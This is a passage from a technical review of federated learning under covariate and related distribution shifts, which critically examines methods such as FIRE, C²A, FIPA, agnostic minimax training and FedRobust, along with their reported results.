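Huang and colleagues give each shift function an exponential form, like the weights in entropy balancing, and estimate it together with the regression. Under covariate shift, overall averages of the covariates help to estimate $w_X$ but provide no information about the regression coefficients. Summaries that involve the outcome, such as the average age of patients who died and of those who survived, do provide information about the coefficients. There must be more summaries than unknown quantities they help to estimate, so a more flexible shift function requires more summaries.

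Huang and colleagues combined 5,095 individual income records with summaries from an earlier survey, in which fewer people had college degrees, and assumed covariate shift. Adding the average covariates in each quarter of the income distribution made the coefficient estimates 1.35 to 1.61 times as efficient, roughly as if they had 35% to 61% more records. In a second application, they used Osaka house prices from two successive years and assumed label shift, and efficiency rose by 19% to 27%. These figures measure precision and would not reveal bias if the assumed shift were wrong. In both applications, they chose the type of shift from what they knew about the data, and they did not estimate both types together.

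## A Fisher-information penalty tied to a validation set

Reweighting patients requires hospitals to compare densities or summary statistics. In *Fisher Information for Robust Federated Cross-Validation*, Khan and Syed (2025) propose FIRE (Fisher Information for Robust fEderated validation), which requires neither. FIRE takes one fixed validation set as the target and changes each training step using a Fisher information matrix computed partly on that set.

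Khan and Syed also claim that splitting a dataset is enough to cause covariate shift, whether the parts are batches that arrive over time or the data of separate clients. This differs from the shifts discussed so far, because the parts of a randomly split dataset all come from the same distribution and differ only by chance.

### From cross-validation folds to clients

The claim came from research on cross-validation, a standard way to estimate how well a classifier will do on new data. In $k$-fold cross-validation, an experimenter divides the data into $k$ parts, called folds, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining one, and repeats until every fold has been the test set. If the input distribution differs between folds, each test involves some covariate shift.

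*Study on the Impact of Partition-Induced Dataset Shift on k-fold Cross-Validation* (Moreno-Torres, Sáez and Herrera, 2012) compares four ways of making folds, all of which give the folds equal sizes and equal shares of each class.

- **Stratified** folds contain random examples from each class.
- **Distribution-balanced** folds separate neighbours. The method hops from each example to its nearest unassigned neighbour of the same class and puts successive examples in different folds.
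- **Optimally balanced** folds do this in small groups. The method spreads a random example and its $k-1$ nearest neighbours over the $k$ folds, then starts again from another random example.
- **Maximally shifted** folds keep neighbours together, so a whole region of inputs can be missing from the training data.

The study compared nine classifiers on 27 datasets and averaged their scores over 200 stratified divisions to find out which classifiers really differed. The table shows how often a single cross-validation experiment found the same significant differences, and how many experiments it took for the scores to settle with five folds.

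| Folds | Differences found | Experiments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimally balanced | 52.7% | 33 |
| Distribution-balanced | 51.7% | 35 |
| Stratified | 38.9% | 37 |
| Maximally shifted | 1.0% | 63 |

The folds have equal sizes, so sample size cannot explain these results. Differences in inputs can make a comparison of classifiers unreliable, and even random folds differ enough to matter. However, the table does not show how much accuracy a classifier loses. The datasets were also small, with 80 to 5,644 examples. The average of a feature in a random sample of $n$ examples typically misses the true average by $1/\sqrt n$ standard deviations, which is 0.35 for a fold of eight patients but only 0.02 for a batch of 3,000 digits. *A Comparative Study of the Use of Stratified Cross-Validation* (Szeghalmy and Fazekas, 2023) later compared stratified and optimally balanced folds on 420 datasets,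 focusing on classes of unequal size.

*Mitigating covariate shift in non-colocated data with learned parameter priors* (2024) moved from measuring this kind of shift to correcting it. Its method, FIcsR, minimises a divergence between the inputs of each part and those of the undivided data. Because this divergence is hard to compute for a neural network, FIcsR approximates it using Fisher information, which it accumulates from part to part. The paper reports accuracy more than 5% above the best competing methods for batches and more than 10% above them for folds.

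The next version, C²A, comes from *Efficient Learning Under Density Shift in Incremental Settings Using Cramér-Rao-Based Regularization*. When it trains on batch $t$, it penalises movement away from the parameters learned on the batch before:

$$L_t(\theta) + \frac{\phi}{2}\sum_j F_{t-1,j}\,(\theta_j - \theta_{t-1,j})^2.$$

Here $F_{t-1,j}$ is the curvature of the previous batch's loss in parameter $j$, so parameters that strongly affect that loss move less. In the regression with clients A and B, suppose a line is fitted first to A's data and then to B's, with $\phi = 1$. A penalty with the full curvature matrix would equal A's loss up to a constant, so the fit would be the pooled optimum, $y = 2$, with an error of 6 on B. C²A uses one number per parameter and ignores how intercept and slope interact, so it gives $y = 1.14 - 0.29x$, with an error of 8.5.

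FIRE followed in October 2025. A further successor, *PICSC* (Khan, Mirza and Syed, 2026), exists mainly as code. It adds a penalty for every pair of batches or folds. For federated clients, it applies a correction only when a signal that combines Fisher information and KL divergence exceeds a threshold. The code's documentation gives no accuracy figures and lists the journal for the accompanying paper as "TBD".

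### The algorithm line by line

Let $g = \nabla_\theta \log p(y|x;\theta)$ be the gradient of the log-likelihood for one example. FIRE initializes the parameters $\theta$ and sets the accumulated matrix $F$ to zero.

1. Compute the matrix $F_V$, the average of $gg^\top$ over the validation set $V$. Repeat this from time to time as $\theta$ changes.
2. For the next batch $B_i$, compute the same average over the batch, $F_{B_i}$.
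3. Mix the two: $F_i = \mu F_{B_i} + (1-\mu)F_V$.
4. Update the accumulated matrix: $F \leftarrow \alpha F + (1-\alpha)F_i$.
5. Take a training step, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\nabla L(B_i) + \lambda F\,\nabla L(B_i)\big)$, and return to step 2.

The settings $\mu$ and $\alpha$ lie between 0 and 1, $\eta$ is the step size, and the penalty strength $\lambda$ defaults to 0.1. The validation set $V$ affects training only through $F_V$. $V$ must be labelled because step 1 uses its true labels.

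FIRE takes larger steps in directions where predictions are sensitive to the parameters. The better-known natural gradient method takes smaller steps in those directions because it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix.

In the federated version, the server sends out the global model and the accumulated matrix. Each client computes its own matrix $F_k$ and returns it, and the server averages these matrices with weights $n_k/N$. Khan and Syed write the objective as

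$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}L_k(\theta) + \lambda F(\theta).$$

The paper's diagram shows each client computing $F_k$ on the shared validation set, but its equations for the federated version use the client's own data. If all clients used the same validation set and parameters, they would all get the same matrix, which would not reflect differences in their data. The paper also suggests that the server could compute the validation matrix and send out a compressed version, so that clients never see the validation examples.

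The full Fisher matrix is far too large to send. The network described for the federated experiments has 535,818 parameters and takes up about 2 megabytes, but half of its symmetric Fisher matrix would take up 574 gigabytes. Khan and Syed therefore use an approximation of rank 50, sent every five rounds, and report that clients upload 1.2 times as much as under FedAvg. That figure is inconsistent with rank 50, because sending fifty vectors as long as the model every five rounds would bring the total to 11 times FedAvg's. It fits a diagonal approximation, which needs only one number per parameter.

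### What the Fisher term measures

Khan and Syed justify the method with a bound on the KL divergence between a batch or client and the validation set. Let $\theta_i$ and $\theta_V$ be the parameters that describe the labels in each. The divergence has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,P_V) = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_i(x)\,\|\,P_V(x)\big) + \mathbb E_{P_i(x)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x;\theta_i)\,\|\,p(y|x;\theta_V)\big)\Big].$$

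The first part compares the inputs, so it measures covariate shift. The other compares the labels given the inputs. If the parameters are close together, the comparison of labels is approximately

$$\tfrac12(\theta_i-\theta_V)^\top F_V\,(\theta_i-\theta_V).$$

The Fisher matrix appears only here. For the inputs, the proof assumes that the density ratio $P_i(x)/P_V(x)$ never differs from 1 by more than some $\gamma < 1$. It then bounds their divergence by

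$$\frac{\gamma^2}{2(1-\gamma)} + \frac{\gamma^3}{3(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The remaining terms of the bound are small if $\gamma$ and the distance between the parameters are small. The theory therefore assumes that covariate shift is limited, and the Fisher term neither estimates nor reduces it.

The assumption is also strict. It requires every density ratio to stay below 2, which keeps the divergence between the inputs below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69). For hospitals A and B, which differ only in their patients' ages, the ratio reaches 9.

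The regression with clients A and B shows how little the Fisher term depends on the shift itself. Suppose the validation set comes from B's distribution and prediction errors are normal with variance 1. The divergence between the clients' inputs is 2 with either model below. If the model is the correct quadratic, both clients have the same best parameters and the Fisher term is zero. If the model is a straight line, the best slopes are $-2$ and $2$, and the term is $\tfrac12 \times 4^2 \times 2 = 16$.

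Doubling 16 gives 32, which is how much A's line increases the error on B, from 2 to 34. The Fisher term therefore measures the harm that a shift does to a particular model, which may be more useful than the size of the shift. But FIRE's training step doesn't contain $\theta_i - \theta_V$. Computing that difference would require fitting $\theta_V$ to the labelled validation set, which would already produce a model for the target.

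Fisher information can measure covariate shift directly if it is computed for the parameters of the input distribution. For normal inputs with variance 1, the Fisher information about the mean is 1. If two such distributions have means a distance $d$ apart, half the squared distance, weighted by this information, is $d^2/2$, which is exactly the KL divergence between them. The normal distributions that Yu and colleagues fitted to compressed patient records have parameters of this kind, but FIRE's matrix concerns the parameters of the classifier.

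Khan and Syed also propose checking their approximation by training a second classifier to distinguish a batch from the validation set. Converting the classifier's outputs into density ratios makes it possible to estimate $\gamma$ and the divergence between the inputs. The paper's tables include no results from this check.

### Two different penalties

The listed training step and the written objective are different methods. The step multiplies the gradient by $I + \lambda F$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Since $F$ has no negative eigenvalues, this product is zero only where the gradient is zero, so the step does not change the stationary points of the training loss. Adding a penalty to the loss would generally move them.

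The objective as written adds a matrix to a number, which is undefined. The simplest repair is to use the trace, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. For a matrix computed on $V$, this is the average squared length of the gradient $g$ on the validation set. The result depends on the labels used to compute $g$. In the textbook Fisher matrix they are drawn from the model's own predictions, whereas FIRE uses the true labels in $V$. The table shows what each version would do in the regression, with unlimited data, B's distribution as the validation set, and one gradient step per round to exclude client drift.

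| Training | Final line | Squared error on B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled loss, no penalty | $y = 2$ | 6 |
| Listed step, $I + \lambda F$ | $y = 2$ | 6 |
| Trace penalty, labels drawn from the model | $y = 2$ | 6 |
| Trace penalty, true labels from $V$, $\lambda = 0.1$ | $y = 2.21 + 0.86x$ | 4.4 |
| Ordinary training on $V$ alone | $y = 2x$ | 2 |

If the labels are drawn from the model, the Fisher matrix of a linear regression depends only on the inputs, so the penalty is constant and has no effect on the fit. If the true labels are used, the penalty is the squared error on each validation example multiplied by $1 + x^2$. This moves the line towards the target, but only because minimizing the penalty indirectly trains the model on the validation labels.

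The paper's convergence theorem for the listed step guarantees that the gradient of the ordinary training loss becomes small, but not that the model fits the validation set better. The theorem also assumes that each batch's gradient equals the overall gradient on average. This is reasonable if the batches come in random order, but not if shifted batches arrive in a fixed sequence.

A neural network has many stationary points, and FIRE could still help by leading training to a better one or reaching one sooner. Even this is doubtful for the tabular data, where Khan and Syed used a diagonal Fisher matrix with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. If they passed the modified gradient to Adam, that division would cancel almost all of a slowly changing factor such as $1 + \lambda F_{jj}$.

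### Federated results

The table gives the percentage accuracy in Khan and Syed's federated experiments. FedCFA, which adds artificial counterfactual examples to local training, was the best competing method in each case. SVHN and the EMNIST digits appear only in the appendix.

| Dataset | Source | FedAvg | FedCFA | FIRE | Gain in points | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | main text | 58.2 | 65.1 | 68.6 | 3.5 | 5.3% |
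| | appendix | 58.2 | 65.2 | 68.6 | 3.4 | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | main text | 42.7 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 1.5 | 3.0% |
| | appendix | 42.7 | 50.7 | 52.6 | 1.9 | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | main text | 23.4 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 0.8 | 2.8% |
| | appendix | 23.4 | 28.9 | 30.1 | 1.2 | 4.2% |
| SVHN | appendix | 61.5 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 2.4 | 3.6% |
| EMNIST digits | appendix | 84.6 | 88.9 | 91.2 | 2.3 | 2.6% |

The gains are reported in relative terms, so an improvement of 1.2 points on a CIFAR-100 score of 28.9 is given as 4.2%. The two versions of the results differ slightly, and the paper does not explain why.

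Khan and Syed report averages over five runs for image data. If the runs are independent, the 3.5-point gain on FEMNIST is about three and a half times its standard error. The gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are at most one and a half times their standard errors, so they could be due to chance.

It is unclear what kind of shift these experiments involve, because Khan and Syed don't give the number of clients or say how they divided the data. FEMNIST is already grouped by writer, but experimenters have to choose how to divide CIFAR-10. If Khan and Syed divided it by class, as is common in federated experiments, the clients had label shift. The description of the network is also incomplete. The network described has 784 inputs and ten outputs, but a CIFAR image has 3,072 values and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes.

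FIRE may also have an advantage because it uses the validation set, which contains 20% of the data, with labels. None of the listed competing methods is designed to use this set. The obvious comparison is FedAvg with the validation examples added to training, or with a final round of training on them, but Khan and Syed report neither. They also don't describe a separate test set, and their abstract refers to accuracy on "shifted validation sets", so FIRE may have used the labels of the same examples on which its accuracy was measured.

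### Shift or sample size

The evidence that splitting causes covariate shift comes from experiments without clients, in which Khan and Syed divided image datasets into 2, 10 or 20 batches and measured accuracy after training on each. The last two columns show results for CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with corrupted images.

| Batches | Data in each | MNIST | MNIST, FIRE | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, FIRE | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C, FIRE |
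|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.8 | 97.9 | 71.5 | 87.7 | 63.9 | 73.3 |
| 2 | 50% | 93.5 | 96.0 | 58.1 | 78.4 | 45.1 | 67.1 |
| 10 | 10% | 91.1 | 91.7 | 52.6 | 53.5 | 22.6 | 61.7 |
| 20 | 5% | 88.7 | 91.2 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 16.2 | 57.2 |

Khan and Syed attribute the fall in MNIST accuracy from 94.8% to 88.7% to covariate shift. But each of the 20 batches holds only 5% of the data, and a network trained on so little data would do worse even without covariate shift.

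The experiments with folds suggest that sample size explains the differences in accuracy. Each model trains on half the data with two folds and on 90% with ten, although ten folds split the data into more and smaller pieces. In Khan and Syed's table of results without FIRE, accuracy is higher with ten folds than with two on 24 of the 27 datasets, although they write that it falls as the number of folds rises. On Ionosphere, a set of radar measurements, accuracy rises from 66.1% to 78.9%. Accuracy thus follows the amount of training data in both sets of experiments. If the number of pieces explained the results, accuracy would fall with more folds.

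FIRE's gains also don't consistently rise with the number of pieces. A method that corrects shift caused by splitting the data should help most with many pieces and hardly at all with one. On CIFAR-10, FIRE added 16.2 points without a split and 1.9 with 20 batches. The gain was larger without a split on six of the eight image datasets. The clearest exception is CIFAR-10-C, where FIRE added 9.4 points without a split and 41 with 20 batches. On the tabular datasets, the average gain was about 5.6 points with two folds and 2.6 with ten.

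Continued training may account for some of the gains. FIRE carries its parameters from one batch to the next, so by the last batch its model has been trained on all of them. Khan and Syed do not say whether the models without FIRE also kept their parameters between batches.

The batch results also overlap with those for C²A. *Efficient Learning Under Density Shift in Incremental Settings Using Cramér-Rao-Based Regularization* reports identical MNIST figures, with and without correction, although C²A uses a different penalty. Its figures for Fashion-MNIST and for K-MNIST, a set of Japanese characters, reappear in the FIRE tables labeled EMNIST and QMNIST. One of these results is still called Fashion-MNIST in the text about FIRE. The tables therefore cannot count as separate evidence for FIRE, and it is uncertain which dataset and which method these rows describe.

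A better test used images rotated by different amounts in training and testing. For Fashion-MNIST, this is close to true covariate shift, since rotating a picture of a shoe doesn't change its label. At the mildest level of shift, the average rotation was 60 degrees in training and 120 in testing. At the strongest, it was 45 degrees in training and 135 in testing.

| Average rotation, training and test | Unweighted training | Best importance-weighting method | FIRE |
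|---|---|---|---|
| 60° and 120° | 64.6 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| 51° and 129° | 54.5 | 57.9 | 57.2 |
| 45° and 135° | 36.3 | 44.8 | 45.4 |

FIRE clearly beats unweighted training here, which is the best evidence in its favour. Its lead over importance weighting is 3.8 points at the mildest shift and nearly disappears at the stronger ones. FIRE's use of validation labels may again explain part of the result, since importance weighting needs only unlabelled inputs from the target.

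### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experimenter could adapt the folds of Moreno-Torres and colleagues to vary the shift while keeping sample size constant. The experimenter would divide CIFAR-10 into 20 equal batches three times, once at random, once with balanced contents and once with maximal shift, and test every model on the same separate test set. The following comparisons would then isolate the possible causes.

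| Comparison | What a difference would indicate |
|---|---|
| All data against one balanced batch | the cost of having fewer examples |
| Balanced against random batches | the cost of chance differences in the inputs |
| Random against maximally shifted batches | the cost of a real difference in the inputs |
| FIRE against the same training with $\lambda = 0$ | the effect of the Fisher matrix |
| FIRE with the right validation set against FIRE with one from another distribution | whether information about the target matters |
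| FIRE against ordinary training that includes $V$ | whether the Fisher matrix is a good use of the labels |

If Khan and Syed are right, random batches should do clearly worse than balanced ones, and FIRE should help most on maximally shifted batches. If sample size explains their results, balanced and random batches should score about the same.

*CovFedAvg* (2026) describes a similar control for federated learning. It shuffles the same training records among the clients but keeps the number of records at each client and the test data unchanged, so any difference in accuracy comes from how the records are distributed. Shuffling also removes label shift and concept shift, so this control alone cannot identify covariate shift. *CovFedAvg* therefore also measures how much the clients differ in their label shares and in their average features within each class.

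### Fisher information in the server's average

FIPA, which Chang, He and Hao (2026), in *Fisher-Informed Parameterwise Aggregation for Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Data*, introduced, uses Fisher matrices to combine the clients' updates. It needs no validation set. Each client $k$ computes the matrix $F_k$ on its own data at the current global model $\theta$, trains as usual, and sends back its update $\Delta_k$ with an approximation of $F_k$. The server then computes

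$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,F^{-1}F_k\,\Delta_k, \qquad F = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}F_k.$$

FedAvg gives all of a client's parameters the same weight. FIPA gives a client more influence over the combinations of parameters that its data determine well. If $F$ has no inverse, the server uses a pseudoinverse.

In the regression with clients A and B, this is exactly the curvature-weighted average, whereas plain averaging ignores curvature. If both clients train to their own optima, FIPA gives the pooled optimum and an error of 6 on B, compared with 10 for FedAvg. To save communication, FIPA keeps only the leading eigenvectors of each $F_k$. With one eigenvector per client instead of two, the line would be $y = 3.24$ and the error 7.5. FIPA can remove client drift, but not the gap between the pooled and target distributions.

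Chang and colleagues tested FIPA under true covariate shift by fitting known functions. In one test, networks learned $\sin(n\pi x)$ from clients that each held a different section of the $x$-axis, so the relation between input and output was the same for every client. FedAvg rapidly got worse as the function oscillated faster, while FIPA's test loss stayed around $10^{-5}$. FIPA also had lower error than FedAvg on a function of two variables divided among nine clients.

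Their image experiments used label skew. For the results below, 100 clients first trained a network with FedRCL, a method that encourages clients to learn similar representations. Training then continued for 100 rounds, either with ordinary averaging or with FIPA, which updated only the final layers. A smaller $\alpha$ means more uneven labels. The table gives the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 during those rounds.

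| Server's rule | $\alpha = 0.05$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.3$ | $\alpha = 0.6$ | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 79.3 | 84.0 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 92.0 |
| FIPA | 81.9 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 92.3 |

The gain shrinks from 2.6 points to 0.3 as the differences between clients disappear, which one would expect if FIPA corrects their effects. The last column also bears on Khan and Syed's claim, because the global model reached 92% even with the data split at random among 100 clients. Training on small parts of the data therefore need not produce a poor model if the server combines what the clients learn.

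FIPA's main drawback is how much clients must upload, because every eigenvector is as long as the part of the model being trained. For ResNet-20, a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters, Chang and colleagues keep fewer than 200 eigenvectors. After 1,000 rounds of FedAvg under the strongest label skew, 15 rounds of FIPA raised the model's best accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 51.0%, compared with 43.1% for 15 more rounds of FedAvg. With 200 eigenvectors, however, a client would upload as much in 15 rounds of FIPA as in about 3,000 rounds of FedAvg, so a comparison at equal communication would have to give FedAvg that many extra rounds.

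## Training for an unknown mixture of clients

FIRE needs labelled examples from the target distribution, but when training begins, often nobody knows who will use the model. For example, expensive phones may supply most of the training data even though most eventual users own cheap ones. *Agnostic Federated Learning* therefore assumes only that the target is some mixture of the clients' distributions, and proposes training the global model for the mixture on which it does worst.

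### The minimax objective

A mixture gives each client $k$ a weight $\lambda_k$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If $\Lambda$ is the set of mixtures that the target might be, the objective is

$$\min_w \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k L_k(w).$$

If $\Lambda$ contains only the mixture given by the clients' data shares, this is FedAvg's objective. If it contains every mixture, the inner maximum is the largest client loss, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. *A Unified Framework for Fair and Personalized Decentralized Learning under Communication Constraints* (2026) uses this to replace the maximum over mixtures with a maximum over clients.

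The training algorithm adjusts the model and the weights together.

1. Each client estimates its loss and its gradient at the current model from a few random examples.
2. The server averages the gradients with the weights $\lambda_k$ and moves the model in the opposite direction.
3. The server raises each $\lambda_k$ in proportion to client $k$'s loss, then replaces the results with the nearest set of weights in $\Lambda$.
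4. After the last step, the server outputs the average of all the models along the way.

In the regression with clients A and B, suppose the current model is B's own line, $y = 2x$, the weights are equal, and the step size for the weights is 0.01. A's loss is 34 and B's is 2, so A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.84 and B's from 0.5 to 0.52. The nearest weights that add up to 1 are 0.66 for A and 0.34 for B, which gives A more influence on the next step.

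If the loss is convex in the parameters, the output's worst-case loss approaches the lowest possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps. Neural networks do not meet this condition. The clients also must contact the server at every step, which prevents client drift but takes a lot of communication. To reduce communication, Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted the objective to federated averaging in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*.

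### The price of unusual mixtures

With finite data, a client's measured loss differs from its true loss, and the difference matters more for some mixtures than for others. Let $R_\lambda(w)$ be the true loss on mixture $\lambda$ and $L_\lambda(w)$ the measured one. *Agnostic Federated Learning* proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model and every mixture in $\Lambda$ satisfy

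$$R_\lambda(w) \le L_\lambda(w) + 2\mathfrak{R}(\lambda) + M\epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{s(\lambda)}{2N}\log\frac{|\Lambda_\epsilon|}{\delta}}.$$

- $\mathfrak{R}(\lambda)$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class of models can fit random noise on the weighted data.
- $M$ is the largest possible loss.
- $\Lambda_\epsilon$ is a finite set of mixtures that comes within $\epsilon$ of every mixture in $\Lambda$. Its size $|\Lambda_\epsilon|$ reflects how many different mixtures the guarantee has to cover.
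- $s(\lambda)$ is the skewness, which measures how far the mixture is from the clients' data shares:

$$s(\lambda) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{(\lambda_k - n_k/N)^2}{n_k/N}.$$

The skewness is 1 when the mixture equals the data shares. Rearranging the formula gives $N/s(\lambda) = 1/\sum_k(\lambda_k^2/n_k)$, which is the effective sample size when all of a client's examples have the same weight. If client A has 100 examples and client B has 900, the effective sample size is 1,000 for the pooled mixture, 360 for an even mixture, and 100 for A alone.

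A guarantee for every mixture is therefore limited by the smallest client's data. With millions of phones, each holding a few examples, it would be too weak to be useful. The paper suggests grouping clients into larger domains, for instance by similarity, native language or the app in which people use the model. It also subtracts a penalty $\mu\,(s(\lambda)-1)$ from the inner maximum to discourage mixtures far from the clients' shares of the data. Setting $\mu = 0$ gives the full minimax objective, and a very large $\mu$ gives pooled training.

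### Equal and unequal data shares

Suppose A and B hold equal amounts of data. The pooled line, $y = 2$, has an error of 6 on each client and so on every mixture of them. No line has a lower worst-case error, because 6 is the lowest possible error on the even mixture. The pooled line is therefore also the minimax line, and training for the worst case doesn't improve on it. The pooled line is still safer than B's own line, which has an error of 2 on B and 34 on A. B's line is better only if B makes up more than 87.5% of the target.

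When B holds 90% of the data, the pooled line moves towards B, but the minimax line is still $y = 2$ because the data shares do not appear in its objective.

| Training | Error on A | Error on B | Error on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 16.6 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Minimax with penalty, $\mu = 1$ | 8.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Minimax | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Minimax training cuts the worst client's error by almost two thirds but raises the pooled error by almost half. The minimax line has a lower error on the target than the pooled line unless B's share of the target is above 76%.

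None of these lines has both errors below 6. Adding the quadratic term would reduce both to zero, so the choice of mixture would no longer matter.

### Experiments with domains

*Agnostic Federated Learning* compares minimax training with training on the pooled data and with training on each domain alone. The first test uses Adult, a census dataset, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One domain contains the 413 people with a doctorate and the other contains the remaining 32,148. The table gives the percentage accuracy of logistic regression, averaged over 50 runs.

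| Training | Doctorate | No doctorate | Pooled test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate only | 73.6 | 53.1 | 53.4 |
| No doctorate only | 69.5 | 82.3 | 82.2 |
| Pooled | 69.6 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Minimax | 71.5 | 80.2 | 80.1 |

Education is one of the dataset's features. If the model received it, the split depends only on the input, so the shift is purely covariate. Minimax training raises accuracy by 1.9 points for people with a doctorate and lowers it by 2.0 points for everyone else. It would have the higher overall accuracy only if people with a doctorate made up more than about 52% of the target, compared with 1.3% of the training data.

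The language experiment combines about 300,000 sentences of film dialogue with about 50,000 longer sentences from written documents. The table gives perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per word. A better model has lower perplexity.

| Training | Documents | Conversation | Pooled test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 84.0 | 615.8 | 415.0 |
| Conversation only | 1,138.8 | 61.0 | 109.0 |
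| Pooled | 97.0 | 62.5 | 68.2 |
| Minimax | 86.3 | 78.5 | 80.0 |

Here the minimax model comes close to the specialist on documents but is much worse than the pooled model on conversation. It has a lower loss than the pooled model only if documents supply at least about two thirds of the words in the target.

Minimax training does not always lower average accuracy, however. In a third test, on Fashion-MNIST, each domain contained one of three kinds of clothing, in equal amounts. Minimax training raised accuracy on shirts, the hardest class, from 71.2% to 74.5%, and average accuracy from 81.8% to 82.3%. The shift in this test is in the labels, since the domain determines the class.

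### Noisy and hard clients

A client may have a high loss because the model neglects it or because its labels are unpredictable. Minimax training treats both cases alike. *Agnostic Federated Learning* gives an extreme example, though for a different purpose, in which two clients share a single input. At client 1 the label is always 1, and at client 2 it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The pooled model gives label 1 a probability of 3/4, and its worst loss is 0.84, at client 2. The minimax model gives label 1 a probability of 1/2, which lowers the worst loss to 0.69.

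The paper uses this example to prove that pooled training can be worse by a constant amount even with unlimited data. But the minimax model is client 2's own best model. Compared with pooled training, it lowers client 2's loss by 0.14 and raises client 1's from 0.29 to 0.69, although client 1's labels are perfectly predictable. The example is also one of concept shift, not covariate shift.

The regression shows the same effect when the clients share the same average relation between input and label. Suppose A and B hold equal amounts of data and A's labels contain random noise with variance 4. With unlimited data, the pooled line remains $y = 2$. The minimax line tilts towards A's own line until the two measured errors, which include the noise, are equal. Without the noise, A's error falls from 6 to 4.5 and B's rises from 6 to 8.5. If the noise variance is 32 or more, the minimax line is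 A's own line, which has an error of 34 on B.

One remedy is to minimise the largest amount by which any client's error exceeds that client's own best error. In the regression this restores $y = 2$ at any level of noise, since both clients' errors then exceed their best by 4. However, each client would have to estimate its own best error, which is difficult with little data.

A client with deliberately corrupted data may also have a high loss. *Federated Multi-Task Learning for Competing Constraints* (Li et al., 2020) identifies a conflict between making accuracy uniform across clients and resisting attacks on training. It proposes multi-task learning, which trains related models for the clients instead of one model for all of them.

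Noise can also make training unstable. At the line $y = 2$ the two clients have equal errors, so in a small sample either one may appear worse by chance. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) warns that training can oscillate when the worst client changes from round to round. Softmax weights reduce this problem because they change smoothly with the losses instead of switching entirely from one client to another.

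The loss of average accuracy is harder to avoid, because it follows from the objective. The user can limit it by ruling out implausible mixtures. If B is known to make up at least 80% of the target, the minimax line in the noise-free regression has an error of 3.7 on B and 10.8 on A. *Agnostic Federated Learning* also describes a way to penalize unlikely mixtures without excluding them, which adds the logarithm of each mixture's prior probability to the inner maximum.

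### Affine changes of the inputs

A mixture can change how common each client's inputs are, but it cannot produce inputs that no client has. Reisizadeh, Farnia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Federated Learning*, instead protect the model against changes to the inputs themselves. They consider affine changes, which replace $x$ with $T_k x + \delta_k$ for every example at client $k$. The vector $\delta_k$ might make all of a camera's pictures brighter, while the matrix $T_k$ could change their contrast or blur them. With $K$ clients and $n$ examples each, the objective is

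$$\min_w \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_{T_k,\,\delta_k} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w;\, T_k x_{k,i} + \delta_k,\, y_{k,i}),$$

where $\lVert T_k - I\rVert_F \le \epsilon_1$ and $\lVert\delta_k\rVert \le \epsilon_2$. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each client gets its own worst change, but the clients all count equally, so this does not protect the worst-off client in the way that agnostic training does.

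Their algorithm, FedRobust, replaces the two limits with a penalty on the squared sizes of $T_k - I$ and $\delta_k$. In every local step, the client moves $T_k$ and $\delta_k$ in the direction that increases the penalised loss and moves the model in the direction that lowers it. This takes much less computation than finding the worst $T_k$ and $\delta_k$ in full at every step. The server averages only the models, and $T_k$ and $\delta_k$ never leave the client.

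The label stays the same when the input moves, so an affine change generally alters $p(y|x)$. It therefore models differences between cameras, which Castro and colleagues call acquisition shift, better than it models strict covariate shift. Suppose we train the regression on B's data alone and allow shifts of up to 1 in either direction, without changing the scale. A shift of $\delta$ adds $b^2\delta^2$ to the mean squared error of a line with slope $b$ whose errors average to zero, so robust training gives a flatter line, $y = 1 + x$ instead of $y = 2x$.

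| Mean of the target inputs | Error of $y = 2x$ | Error of $y = 1 + x$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (client A) | 34 | 15 |
| 1 (client B) | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 34 | 63 |

The flatter line helps on A, where the parabola bends upwards again, but hurts at the same distance on the other side, where the labels keep rising. A model that is robust when inputs move and their labels stay the same therefore may not be robust to covariate shift.

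Reisizadeh and colleagues tested FedRobust on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten clients, each holding 5,000 images. They applied a small random affine change to each client's training images. For the test images, they searched within a given limit for the affine change that most degraded the model's performance. FedRobust was up to 54% more accurate than FedAvg on CIFAR-10 and did better in most tests than two forms of adversarial training, which change each image separately. It also trained four times as fast as the stronger of the two.

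These results show how much a worst-case change can harm FedAvg, but not how much differences between ordinary cameras do. The random changes in training moved a typical pixel by only about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the test changes came from the same family that FedRobust prepares for. NeurIPS reviewers of *Robust Federated Learning* (2020) objected that the affine model is limited and that ten clients with artificial splits are unrealistic. The meta-review lists the restriction to affine changes as a key weakness.

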